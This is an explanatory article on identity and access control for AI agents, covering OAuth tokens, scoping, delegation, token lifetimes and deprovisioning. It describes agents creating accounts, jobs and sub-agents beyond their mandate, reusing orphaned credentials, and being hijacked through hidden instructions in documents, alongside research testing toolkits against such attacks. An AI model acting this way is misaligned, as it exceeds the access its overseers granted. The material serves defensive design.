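# Short-lived credentials, scoped tokens and deprovisioning for AI agents

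## What an agent's access consists of

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions in other systems, such as querying a database, sending an e-mail or starting a job on a server. To do this it needs credentials. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof that a caller may act, such as a key, a token or a certificate. An organisation can make an agent's credentials narrow, so that they permit only some operations, and short-lived, so that they expire after minutes or hours. It can also revoke a credential, which means cancelling it before it expires. Deprovisioning means removing all the accounts, credentials and permissions held by someone or something whose role has ended.

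Identity engineers developed short-lived credentials, scoped tokens and deprovisioning for employees and ordinary software, and the adaptation to agents is recent and unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, South (2025) starts from the view that an agent calling an outside service is a client application like any other. That is a fair starting point, since agents mostly gain access the same way as other software. Ending that access is harder, because cancelling an agent's credentials stops its own calls but may not stop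 any jobs, processes or accounts it set up while it had access.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the image of a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door and a guard at the door. The guard has to know which users may enter, and users need a reliable way to identify themselves. Usually the guard checks that something the user has matches something the guard knows.

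Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what the requester may do. A payroll program can prove its identity and still have no permission to read medical files.

Some credentials give access without establishing who is using them. An API key is a fixed string that a service issues to a customer's software, and whoever has the string can call the service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, points out that such a key does not prove identity at all. It shows only that the caller has the key. The same is true of a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it.

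When an agent acts for a person, the two are separate callers, and both identities have to be established. The service has to authenticate the agent's software, and somebody has to authenticate the person and record what that person meant to delegate. (Delegation is passing some of one's own authority to another person, program or agent.) South reports that services often log an agent's call so that it looks identical to the user's own. That leaves very little evidence for anyone who later tries to work out what the agent did.

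### One OAuth exchange

OAuth is the standard method for giving software limited access without handing over a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with the older practice of sharing passwords. The outside application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit which resources it reaches or for how long. To revoke one application's access, the owner has to change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any application exposes everything the password protects.

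People have returned to the habit with agents. NIST describes people giving agents their personal and company logins as a common pattern, and the 2012 list of objections applies to it unchanged.

In an invented example, a firm gives an agent a mandate, meaning a task, a set of permissions and an end date. The task is to move the firm's billing reports from an old database to a new one. The mandate ends on day 10 at 17:00.

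OAuth has four parties. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here the head of billing. The client is the software that wants access, here the agent. The authorization server issues the tokens; in this firm it belongs to the central login system. The resource server holds the data and answers requests for it, here the databases. On day 1 the exchange runs as follows:

1. The agent's software sends the head of billing's browser to the authorization server. The request names the client, the permissions it wants and an address to return to.
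2. The authorization server authenticates the head of billing and establishes whether she approves. Her password goes to this server and never to the agent.
3. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the agent's address with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it live for ten minutes at most.
4. The agent's software sends the code straight to the authorization server and authenticates itself at the same time.
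5. The server checks the code, the client and the return address. It then issues an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
6. The agent presents the access token with each request to a database. The database validates the token and, if it is good, serves the request.

The person authenticates in step 2, and the software authenticates in step 4. OAuth is a protocol for authorization and does not define how a person logs in, so firms commonly add another protocol, such as OpenID Connect, to authenticate users.

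The access token is the credential an agent presents when it uses a service. Its scope is the set of operations and resources that the token permits. In the protocol, a scope is a list of words that the authorization server defines. The billing agent might request `reports.read`, `reports.write`, `mail.send` and `database.admin`, where `database.admin` lets it schedule jobs and create accounts. The server may grant less than the client requested, in which case it must report the granted scope to the client.

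Access tokens usually expire soon; the one in Hardt's sample response lasts 3,600 seconds. After that, the database returns an error, and the agent sends its refresh token to the authorization server, never to the database, to get a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. Nobody has to approve this exchange. So although each access token lasts an hour, the agent can keep its access for as long as the server accepts the refresh token. How long that should be is a separate design decision.

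Software can also get access without a person taking part, through OAuth's client credentials grant. It authenticates itself and receives a token for its own resources or for resources to which someone arranged access beforehand. This grant suits jobs that run at night with no one at a browser.

Agents now use OAuth largely through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language models to outside tools. South notes that MCP's first design had no authentication and that its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1. The July 2026 MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to implement an OAuth extension that clients use to find the right authorization server.

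*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), which is still a draft, merges the 2012 standard with later security corrections. The 2012 standard offered four ways to obtain a token. The draft leaves out the one that let the client handle the user's password.

The same draft explains that an OAuth authorization server evaluates the firm's access policy only when it creates a token. If the token itself represents the permissions, the database only has to validate the token and need not check the policy again. Hardt and colleagues present this as a simplification, and it is, because otherwise the firm would have to keep every resource server's copy of the policy up to date or have the servers call a central server on every request. But it also makes access harder to end, because the decision can become outdated while the token is still valid. Suppose the head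 of billing changes her mind on day 4, ten minutes after the agent collected a fresh one-hour token. If the firm uses tokens that are only references for a server to look up, the lookup can reveal the change. If its tokens contain the permissions and a signature, a database that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the agent's token for another fifty minutes.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

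Saltzer and Schroeder gave eight design principles for protecting information, but cautioned that the principles work best as warnings, not as absolute rules. Two of the eight apply to everything that follows.

Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle is mainly meant to limit damage from accidents and errors, although the security field thinks mostly about attackers. It also reduces unintended interactions between powerful programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when investigating suspected misuse of a privilege.

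Least privilege is awkward to apply to the billing agent. The agent needs to read and write reports on most of its ten days, but it may need `database.admin` for just an hour. A token with all four permissions fits the mandate as a whole but is far too broad for nearly every step in it. The firm can't issue a separate token for each step in advance, because the agent works out its steps as it goes. South also says that approving a flexible agent's permissions ahead of time is at odds with least privilege.

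NIST adds that agents may try several ways to reach a goal, and that one with broad access could delete a whole dataset in the process. Even a tightly limited agent might find orphaned credentials left over from an earlier project and use them to gain more access. A scope applies to only one token, so it doesn't stop the agent from using other credentials it finds.

Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and noted that it requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and wrote that such systems must update those results if someone's authority changes.

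An access token fits that description quite closely, because it is the remembered result of a check that the authorization server made earlier. OAuth does not break the rule outright, since the database still inspects the token on every request, but the decision recorded in the token may be old. Giving the token a short lifetime limits how old that decision can be.

The 1975 paper also describes two problems with changing permissions that apply almost unchanged to agents. One arises when an owner withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but cutting him off at once may severely disrupt his work. The other is how to determine whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. That depends on whether O'Hara has access today, whether he can change the list of people who have access, and whether he can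 change who controls that list. By this test, the billing agent has more access than its token suggests, because `database.admin` lets it create an account that can hold permissions of its own.

### When a role ends

When an employee leaves, the personnel department records the departure and the firm's identity system closes the person's accounts. The standard protocol for this is SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), which synchronises access rights with personnel records as people join, change jobs and leave. This works fairly well because most of an employee's access depends on the employee logging in, so closing the login usually ends it. There were exceptions even before AI agents, since a departing system administrator can leave scheduled jobs and shared passwords behind.

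With agents, though, it stops being an occasional one:

- An agent chooses its own steps, so the person who wrote the mandate may not know what the agent touched or made.
- It runs unattended. South describes agents that carry out tasks hours or days after the user's instruction, when nobody is watching.
- It can start other agents and pass authority to them, and South finds no clear mechanism for making that authority narrower at each step.
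- It creates things that run without it, often because the task calls for exactly that.

Employees can do all of this too, but NIST notes that agents can work at a speed and scale far beyond a person's. In an afternoon, an agent can leave behind the kind of unneeded access that an administrator leaves over years.

South argues that revoking a decommissioned agent's current credentials is not enough. The white paper points to an experimental extension of SCIM that would give each agent its own record, with owners and group memberships. Deleting the record would signal every connected system to remove the agent and all its permissions. South reports no trial of this proposal. Deletion would also reach only what the firm's records connect to the agent, so it would miss an account the agent created under another name if nobody recorded the link.

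The billing agent has reached this point by the afternoon of day 10. The reports are in the new database, and along the way the agent has started or made five things that the mandate never mentioned:

- a sub-agent, which compares each moved report with the original
- a nightly export, which runs at 02:00 and copies the day's new invoices across
- a service account (an account that belongs to software and not to a person) with its own key, for jobs that have to log in while the agent is not running
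- a webhook, an automatic call to another system when an event occurs, which alerts the accounting system whenever a report changes
- 400 e-mails in the outgoing queue, which tell the readers of the reports where to find them now

Each had a sensible reason and broke no rule. The first four are durable objects, which are things an agent made that can keep acting or granting access after its session ends. The e-mails are in-flight work, which a system has accepted but not yet carried out. If the firm cancels the agent's token at 17:00, which of the five stop?

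## Giving the agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs

Whether the firm can later find a service account the agent created depends partly on the identity and permissions the firm gave the agent on day 1. If the agent created the account using the head of billing's login, the logs list her as the creator, and anyone who searches on day 10 for things the agent made will miss it. The search could find the account if the agent had worked under its own identity. An agent without permission to create accounts could not have made it.

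### Five kinds of identity

A firm can let an agent identify itself with an API key that several programs share, a person's login, a service account, a workload identity, or a delegated token that names both the agent and the person it acts for. A workload identity belongs to a running program, and the best-known standard for it is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). An issuing service inspects the program that asks for an identity, for instance to see which machine it runs on, and gives it a short-lived signed document that renews automatically.

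| Identity | What the logs show about a call | What the firm can cancel without harming others |
|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | That the caller had the key | Nothing. Every program that uses the key loses access |
| Borrowed user login | The person, as if she had made the call herself | Very little. A new password also cuts off anything else that relied on the old one |
| Service account | The account, but not who asked for the work | The account, provided that no other program uses it |
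| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | The running program, but not who asked for the work | That program's identity |
| Delegated token naming user and agent | The person and the agent | This agent's permission to act for this person. Her login and the agent's work for other people continue |

The options at the top of the table seem to be the common ones. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. Both figures come from an industry source, so they are probably not accurate to the decimal place. A shared key is the least work to set up, but someone who later wants to cancel it can't tell what else will break.

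Workload identity is the most mature of the five for proving which program is calling. It proves only that the program is a known one, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that this gives no assurance about what the program will do next. It also requires the firm to control the machines. South notes that another company can't see those machines, so it has no basis for trusting what the issuing service found when it inspected the program.

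A firm can combine these methods. The billing agent could use a workload identity to prove which program it is and a delegated token to prove that the head of billing authorised the work. The nightly export runs for the firm rather than for an individual user, so an account of its own is reasonable, as long as the firm's records name an owner and the agent that made it.

### Naming the user and the agent in one token

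South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, define authenticated delegation by what an outside service can verify. The service should be able to confirm that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using. Their design has three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one that ordinary logins already produce.
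- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token states what the user allows and for how long. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two, so a service can check that all three belong together.

The paper, which is a proposal, gives an invented example of a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's own credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal identifies it as the doctor and includes a video assessment in the file. The agent ignores the video and writes a diagnosis with a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. With an agent-ID token that listed this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. The example shows why a service might want to know more about an agent than its name.

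Much of this is possible with an existing standard. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a client can trade one token for another. The client sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server can then issue a token that names both. For the billing agent, the contents might be:

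```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://new-db.firm.example",
  "exp": 1793640600,
  "sub": "head-of-billing",
  "scope": "reports.read reports.write",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the server that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent. A database that logs both fields can show which agent acted for which person, which it couldn't do if the agent had used the person's own login.

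The actor token is optional, though, and a client that omits it can get only an impersonation token, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the head of billing to the database. A firm can therefore adopt token exchange and end up with the same logs as before. The standard also has a `may_act` field, which can be included in the person's token to name the party that may act for her, so the server can refuse an exchange by any other agent.

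When the billing agent passes work to its sub-agent, the server can put one `act` field inside another:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "report-checker",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" }
}
```

The outer name is the current actor and the inner name is the earlier one. This helps an investigator but is less useful to the database, because Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a call. If the firm bars anything the billing agent started from touching customer records, the database can't enforce that rule from this field without departing from the standard. McGuinness (2026), in the single-author draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing standards have no consistent way to represent these actors across different types of token. A firm that uses several login systems should therefore expect to do some of the matching itself.

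### Limiting where a token works and what it permits

An agent with a known identity can still do harm, so the firm also has to limit its token. One limit is the token's audience, the server or servers that should accept it. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines a way for the client to tell the authorization server which resource it wants to reach, so that the server can issue a token for that resource alone. An agent's token stolen from the old database then won't work on the mail server.

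The client has to check which audience its token was issued for. McGuinness and Hanson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, propose that the authorization server identify the resource in its token response, because a client that mixes up two resources may send a valid token to the wrong one.

A token that lists several scopes and several servers as its audience permits every scope at every server. The billing agent needs to read from the old database and write to the new one. If it requests `reports.read` and `reports.write` for both, it gets a token that can overwrite the originals it is meant to copy. It could instead request a separate token for each database, or use a token format that ties each action to a location.

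Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, provide that format. They observe that a scope word is good enough for "read my profile" but can't express a payment of 45 euros to one named merchant. Their standard lets the client send a list of structured objects in a parameter called `authorization_details`. If the mandate runs from 1 to 10 November, the billing agent's request on day 1 might contain:

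```json
[
  {
    "type": "report_access",
    "locations": ["https://old-db.firm.example"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["billing_reports"],
    "identifier": "archive-2015-2026",
    "until": "2026-11-10T17:00:00Z"
  },
  {
    "type": "report_access",
    "locations": ["https://new-db.firm.example"],
    "actions": ["read", "write"],
    "datatypes": ["billing_reports"],
    "identifier": "reports-main",
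    "until": "2026-11-10T17:00:00Z"
  }
]
```

- `type` is the only required field. It names the kind of permission, and the firm's definition of that kind determines which other fields the object may contain.
- `locations` gives the server. The agent may read at the first address, and may read and write at the second.
- `actions` lists what the agent may do there. Neither object includes deleting.
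- `datatypes` limits the request to billing reports, so customer records in the same database stay out of reach.
- `identifier` picks out one collection of reports.
- `until` is the end of the mandate. The standard has no such field, but it lets a firm add its own.

The standard also suggests a `privileges` field for levels such as `admin`, but it is deliberately left out of this request. The authorization server uses the objects to ask the head of billing for her consent, and the databases then enforce what she approved.

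The server must reject any object with a field it doesn't recognise, so that if the agent's developer misspells `until`, the agent gets an error instead of a permission without an end date.

Structured requests have two practical weaknesses. First, no standard method exists for deciding whether one request asks for less than another. The `write` permission may include `read` in one system but not in another, so the firm has to program the comparison for each type of request. Second, clients rely on prior agreement to learn which types a server supports, as Zehavi (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*. An agent that meets an unfamiliar service halfway through a task therefore doesn't know what it can ask for.

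South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's plain instruction into structured permission rules, which the user then corrects and approves. They advise against relying on the plain instruction alone, since a phrase like "sensitive data" has no fixed meaning. They also recommend limiting resources first and tasks second, because ordinary software can enforce "read only this directory", while "draft a financial report" doesn't correspond to any fixed set of operations. The user still has to notice when the translation is wrong, and South and colleagues leave the reliability of these translations to later work.

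### Passing on less than the agent has

The sub-agent needs only read access to both databases to make its comparisons. Attenuation means giving it a version of the billing agent's token that has fewer permissions and to which no recipient can add more.

Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, do this with a chain of codes. They rely on a function called HMAC, which takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The database has a secret key K and proceeds as follows:

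```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 481")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "billing reports only")
```

The database gives the billing agent the token's name and the code `s0`. The agent adds the restriction "read only", uses `s0` as the key to calculate `s1`, and leaves `s0` out of the copy it passes on. The sub-agent receives the name, the restriction and `s1`. It can add a further restriction by calculating `s2`, but to remove "read only" it would need `s0`, which it never received. When the token comes back, the database starts from K, repeats the calculation, and compares the result with the code on the token. If they match, it checks that the call obeys every restriction.

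The billing agent can do all this without contacting anyone. Token exchange gives a similar result by having the authorization server issue the sub-agent a narrower token. According to South, going through the server takes time but keeps the policy in one place, while offline formats such as macaroons are fast but make delegated rights harder to revoke.

Attenuation prevents the sub-agent from widening the permissions it receives, but a careless billing agent can still hand over its own token without narrowing it. A firm that wants permissions narrowed at every step has to require it at a point the agents can't bypass.

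### Separate permissions for things that last

All these limits apply to a token and the tokens derived from it, but not to an account that the agent creates. The billing agent's service account has its own key, and none of the restrictions on the agent's token apply to that key. An agent with a one-hour token and permission to create accounts can use that hour to produce a credential that lasts for years.

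For this reason, the rights to create accounts, issue keys, schedule jobs, create webhooks and start sub-agents should each be a separate permission. In the example, `database.admin` combines most of these rights with harmless maintenance, so a manager who approves it for one scheduled job also lets the agent create any number of accounts.

Separating the permissions costs less than it may seem, because agents need them rarely. The billing agent reads thousands of reports in ten days, but it schedules one job. On day 6, when it discovers that new invoices arrive daily, it could ask for exactly that:

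```json
{
  "type": "scheduled_job",
  "locations": ["https://new-db.firm.example"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "nightly-invoice-export",
  "max_jobs": 1,
  "delete_after": "2026-11-10T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The head of billing now has to decide whether this job should exist and whether it should stop on day 10. If she wants the export to continue, she can say so and name an owner. Either way, the firm has a record of the job from the moment the agent asked for it.

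The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) already treats creating a user, creating an access key for that user and creating a schedule as separate actions in its permission system. It also has a policy called a permissions boundary, which limits an account to actions that both the boundary and the account's ordinary policies allow. If an account's ordinary policy grants it everything but its boundary covers only reading reports, it can only read reports.

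A firm can use a permissions boundary to let an agent create users safely. It allows the agent to create a user only with a particular boundary attached, and denies it the right to remove or edit that boundary. The agent can then give the user any policies, but the user's permissions can't exceed the boundary. The boundary can include a date after which it allows nothing. Scheduled jobs need a separate control, since each runs under a role, and AWS lets the firm restrict which roles the agent may assign to a job.

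In AWS, a policy attached to a resource, such as a storage folder, can sometimes grant a user access that the permissions boundary doesn't mention, so the firm needs explicit denials for anything important. A more general problem is that an agent can sometimes use an ordinary permission to create something that lasts. If an existing job runs every script in a certain folder, for example, an agent that can write to that folder can schedule work. Someone has to check each system for these cases.

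### What current systems lack

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources from about 180 screened. It argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to someone's authority, confine it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that do all three reliably. The main gaps it identifies are enforcement when an agent calls a tool and limits on what many individually permitted calls can add up to.

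Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and rated the main standards. They judged SPIFFE-type workload identity ready for production. They found that OAuth handles delegation from a person to one agent well, but not onward through several agents. SAML, an older standard for logging in to company systems, failed their evaluation because it assumes a person at a browser. These ratings are judgements based on reading documents. The OAuth rating is consistent with the rules for the `act` field, which records a chain of agents but which services must mostly disregard.

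Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, went further and ran some tests. They start from the assumption that an attacker controls everything the agent's model produces, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. They then ask whether the agent can still exceed what somebody delegated to it. They consider four attacks:

- misusing a permission that the agent legitimately has
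- replaying a stolen token
- acquiring permissions beyond the task
- taking over a sub-agent that has too much access

They derive eight requirements from these, including that each delegation can only narrow access, that a token works only for the program that received it, and that software outside the model makes every authorization decision.

They applied this to LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are toolkits for building agents, and to MCP's authorization specification. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. None of the three toolkits stopped any of the four attacks by default, and none met any of the eight requirements. MCP did somewhat better because it requires audience limits, which partly protect against stolen tokens, but it doesn't narrow access when one agent delegates to another.

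The toolkit result is believable, partly because it is unsurprising. None of the three toolkits is presented as an authorization system, so a developer who uses one has to add the controls. Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph by a different method. The MCP ratings are less reliable. One of the paper's tables lists MCP as having partial revocation and key rotation but no audit trail, while another lists a partial audit trail but no revocation or key rotation. The tables cover slightly different questions, but that hardly explains the discrepancy.

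Deployed MCP servers may be less secure than the specification. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covered 7,973 live servers and found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers it tested had at least one flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It issues a new, narrower token at each delegation and checks every call. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the main agent's token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, as Dantuluri and Sundi had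 predicted.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The authors work for a company that sells a product in this field, they haven't released the broker, and they tested it without a live model. The figure of 1.5 mostly reflects how small they made the delegated tasks, and they acknowledge that it depends on the tasks' relative size. They report that the broker blocks misuse of legitimate permissions, but a broker that checks only permissions can't stop misuse that falls within them. If a hidden instruction makes the billing agent write wrong figures into a report, the broker would allow it because the agent has the `reports.write` permission.

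Counting actions also ignores how much harm each one can do. Creating an administrator account counts as one action out of 8,100, the same as reading one file. A sub-agent with 1.5 reachable actions is well confined unless one of them is creating an administrator account.

### When nobody knows the steps in advance

Often nobody can say which permissions a task needs, although everything so far assumes that someone can. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from company records. It can process the records on the firm's own machines or send them to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but only the second discloses the records to another company, so the permission the agent needs depends on the route it takes.

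MiniScope waits for the agent to propose a plan, then selects permissions that cover it. This is sensible when the agent can plan several steps at a time, but it depends on how finely the service divides its permissions. If a database offers only `database.admin`, the agent needs that permission even to schedule one job, and a better planner won't help. The agent's plan may also change after the next result, and MiniScope then has to select permissions again.

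Progent, another of the systems, needs no plan. It checks each tool call and its details against a set of rules. The rules can become stricter during the task, but loosening them requires the user's approval. Zhou and Zhang note that Progent relies on a correct understanding of what each tool does. A rule that blocks the `create_job` tool will miss a job the agent schedules with a command sent through a general database tool.

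Such checks take little computing time. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per decision when their own broker applied simple rules on a laptop, whereas a model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond. Their company's product also uses a separate AI model to examine requests, which they say takes around 190 milliseconds per request.

Approvals are the burdensome part, because they take a person's attention. South gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget and makes hundreds of calls within seconds. Anyone asked to approve each call would soon approve them all without reading them. South and colleagues add that it is difficult to decide which calls should require approval, and that a wrong decision can let a critical operation run without it.

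A person's limited attention is probably best used on the permissions that create durable objects, and rules can handle the thousands of reads and writes. The billing agent would then have interrupted the head of billing perhaps five times in ten days, few enough that she could reasonably be expected to read each request. Those requests would have been for the sub-agent, the export, the service account, its key and the webhook.

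Even with better plans and rules, checking each of the agent's calls doesn't cover actions it schedules to run later. The check happens when the agent schedules the export on day 6. The export runs under the service account at 02:00 the next morning, when there is no agent call to check.

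## Choosing how long access lasts

An access token can remain valid after the decision to grant access no longer holds, so the firm must carefully choose T, the lifetime of the billing agent's access tokens.

Suppose the head of billing cancels the whole project on day 8. The authorization server issues no more tokens, but nobody revokes the one the agent already has. If the cancellation is equally likely to fall at any point in that token's life, and x is the token's age at that moment, the average time left is

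```
(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (T − x) dx = T/2
```

and the longest is T. A smaller T leaves less time but means issuing more tokens. Ten days of continuous work is 14,400 minutes, which gives:

| Token lifetime T | Tokens issued in ten days | Average time left over | Longest time left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,880 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 960 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 240 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

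Software usually renews a token slightly early so that a slow server doesn't interrupt the work. Renewing r minutes before expiry raises the average leftover to (T + r)/2, because the agent's newest token never has less than r minutes left. Five-minute tokens renewed a minute early leave three minutes on average, and the server must issue 3,600 of them.

When a mandate ends on schedule, no token has to outlive it. The billing agent's mandate ends on day 10 at 17:00, so the authorization server can make the last token expire then, whatever T is. T matters when a mandate ends early because someone cancels it or suspects misuse.

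A rough way to choose T is to weigh the two costs against each other. Let D be the length of the mandate, c the average cost of issuing one token (mostly the risk that a renewal fails and interrupts the work), and h the expected harm from each minute of leftover access. The total cost is cD/T + hT/2, which is lowest at

```
T = √(2cD/h)
```

If one renewal in 10,000 fails, each failure costs 50 euros and each leftover minute costs one euro, then c is 0.005 euros and T is 12 minutes. These prices are invented, and nobody can estimate h accurately, but because of the square root, an error in h changes T by a smaller factor. If the true harm is four times as high, the best T is 6 minutes, so 12 minutes is only twice as long as it should be.

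The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, which is reasonable for reading or overwriting reports. But creating an administrator account takes about a second, and no practical T is short enough to prevent it.

### What AWS and Google allow

Each provider limits the values of T the firm can choose. AWS lists the limits for its temporary credentials, and Google Cloud's *Token types* lists those for Google's. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account* gives the conditions for a lifetime longer than an hour.

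| Credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS `AssumeRole` | 15 minutes | 1 hour | The role's own setting, up to 12 hours |
| AWS `GetSessionToken` or `GetFederationToken`, called by an ordinary user | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Google service account token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour, or 12 hours if the organisation's policy permits it |

`AssumeRole` gives a program the permissions of a role for a limited time. A firm that relies on it can't issue five-minute tokens. The second row shows a more serious problem. A developer who doesn't specify a lifetime gets a 12-hour credential, and if the agent's work ends early, the credential stays valid for another six hours on average.

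Google also issues agent-specific tokens that last an hour by default. Google Cloud provides no way to revoke these or its service account tokens. A firm can still remove the permissions behind such a token, but the token stays valid until it expires.

### The estimate of 21,666 agent-hours

Long lifetimes are most wasteful when tasks are short. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, imagines 100 agents that complete tasks in two minutes with 15-minute tokens, "across 1,000 daily cycles". Each token outlives its task by 13 minutes, and Artis puts the total at 21,666 agent-hours a day:

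```
100 agents × 1,000 tasks × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes ≈ 21,667 hours
```

The multiplication is right, but 1,000 two-minute tasks in a row take more than 33 hours. An agent can complete at most 720 in a day, which brings the total down to 15,600 hours. To complete all 100,000 tasks in a day, the firm would need about 139 agents running continuously.

The unit is misleading too, because the total measures token-hours. A hundred agents have only 2,400 hours a day between them, but each has six or seven leftover tokens at any moment, and the total counts every one. If all the tokens permit the same things, a thief gains little from having seven instead of one. The extra tokens matter when tasks differ, because an old token may give access to something the current task doesn't need.

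Artis recommends five-minute tokens based on his own design. They would still stay valid for three minutes after a two-minute task ends, which adds up to 3,600 token-hours a day at 720 tasks per agent. His claim that this extra time falls to "near zero" holds only if something also cancels each token when its task ends.

### Leases and automatic renewal

A lease is a right that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server checked with every computer that held a lease on a file before changing it. If one of them had crashed, the server could wait for its lease to run out. This is also useful for access control, because a firm that can't reach an agent can wait for the agent's access to end.

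An access token that the agent renews with a refresh token works like a lease, but access ends only when the renewals stop. If the agent's software renews automatically and the server grants every request, 2,880 five-minute tokens add up to ten days of unbroken access. This is standing access, meaning access that exists whether or not a task currently needs it. The short lifetime still limits a thief who copies only the access token, but it doesn't limit the agent.

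Refresh tokens can last a very long time. Google Cloud keeps a user's refresh token valid until the user withdraws consent or another event cancels it, though a session limit applies if the token covers Google Cloud's own services. Avoiding refresh tokens doesn't necessarily shorten access. According to Google Cloud, a program that impersonates a service account gets no refresh token and has to repeat the impersonation when its access token expires. But a script can do that every hour for as long as the program has the role that lets it create tokens.

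A cap on renewals gives the lease a definite end. If each token lasts for time T and can be renewed at most n times, access lasts no longer than (n + 1)T, so five-minute tokens with 11 renewals give at most an hour of access. Artis includes such a cap, along with a log entry for each renewal and a rule that no renewal may add permissions. An agent that reaches the cap needs a new grant, so the cap is useful only if whoever issues that grant checks whether the task still needs access.

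The firm can also link renewal to the state of the task, which works better than counting if the firm has a reliable record of that state. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a component that checks the mandate before it authenticates the agent to a service. The component signs the statement that the agent needs to get a short-lived token only if the mandate is unexpired and covers both the service and the action.

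Surapani and colleagues suggest recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. If the authorization server renews tokens only for active agents, the firm can suspend the billing agent and end its access within T while keeping its record available to investigators. The review also lists events that should lead to revocation, such as finishing a task, a change of model or prompt, and abnormal call patterns. The server could refuse the next renewal after any of these.

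Information about whether the task is finished has to come from a source other than the agent. Otherwise an agent that wrongly treats its task as unfinished can keep renewing its access indefinitely.

### Heartbeats from the parent agent

Sub-agents need a lease of their own, because they can continue working after the agent that started them has stopped. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, makes a sub-agent's access depend on regular signed messages from its parent. With the recommended settings, the billing agent and its sub-agent would use them as follows:

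1. Every 10 seconds, the billing agent signs a heartbeat, a short message that contains the number of the current 10-second period.
2. It sends the heartbeat to the sub-agent, which includes the latest one whenever it authenticates to a database.
3. The database checks the signature with a stored copy of the billing agent's public key. It then compares the period number with its own clock and rejects any heartbeat that is too old.

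When the billing agent stops, its last heartbeat soon becomes too old to use. The longest the sub-agent can continue is

```
30 s maximum age + 10 s interval + clock error ≈ 40 s
```

The database doesn't need to contact a central server, so the limit holds even during a network failure. Deochake calls the limit a 90-fold improvement over a one-hour token that nobody revokes. The improvement over a five-minute token is 7.5-fold.

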